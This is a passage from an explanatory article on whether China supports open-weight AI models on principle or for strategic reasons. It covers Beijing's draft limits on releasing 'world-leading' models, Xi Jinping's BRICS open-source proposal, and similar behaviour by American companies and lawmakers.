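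MacCarthy had already written in July, before the October draft, that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now. She describes anxiety among foreign start-ups and research institutions that had come to depend on Chinese models. They could keep the models they had, but these would gradually become outdated if China limited new releases.

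### Is openness a principle?

Chinese leaders present openness as a principle. At a summit of the BRICS group of large developing economies in September 2026, Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community for its members. In July he had promised 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for people from developing countries. Chinese companies kept publishing strong models throughout the summer. Beijing could have stopped Z.ai from releasing a model with such advanced hacking abilities if it had cared only about its own advantage.

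Yet that model was comparable to an American model from the spring, so publishing it did not give up a lead. A follower has less to lose by giving its models away, because it cannot charge as much as the leader and free models can win users who would otherwise never have considered it. The leader has more revenue to protect and more knowledge that rivals would like to copy. On this view, a country is likely to become less open as it catches up, and the draft limits came just as Chinese models were approaching the frontier.

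Concern about safety could also explain the timing. A model near the frontier is more likely to be dangerous, so a government worried about misuse would begin restricting exports at about the same stage as one guarding its advantage. Parts of the draft fit each explanation. A government might want to ban tools for attacking infrastructure even if its models were far behind, because that ban depends on what a model can do. The limit on "world-leading" models fits the strategic explanation better, since it depends on how they compare with everyone else's. Charles Li, chief analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees advanced cyber capabilities as "strategic assets".

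Alibaba's decision is harder to interpret. The company may have wanted customers to pay, apart from any concern about the law or misuse. The House committees believe Chinese developers have begun to make money from the users they attracted with free models.

Americans have behaved similarly. The companies with the strongest models keep them closed, even when they sign letters praising openness. The House committees want tighter limits on China's access to American technology, but they also want public support for open-weight models, where they think America is behind. This combination is easier to explain as strategy than as a general belief in openness or secrecy.

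Some organisations seem to favour openness on principle. The Linux Foundation and Mozilla, which both signed the July letter, had supported open software for decades before anyone saw it as a way to compete with China. But they do not decide what the leading companies release or what governments allow those companies to export.

No Chinese company has held an undisputed overall lead in AI, so China's support for openness has not yet faced its clearest test. If a company took that lead and still published its best weights with Beijing's approval, the case that China supports openness on principle would be much stronger. If Beijing instead restricted a "world-leading" model that had no unusual ability to cause harm, the decision would be hard to explain except as an attempt to keep an advantage.
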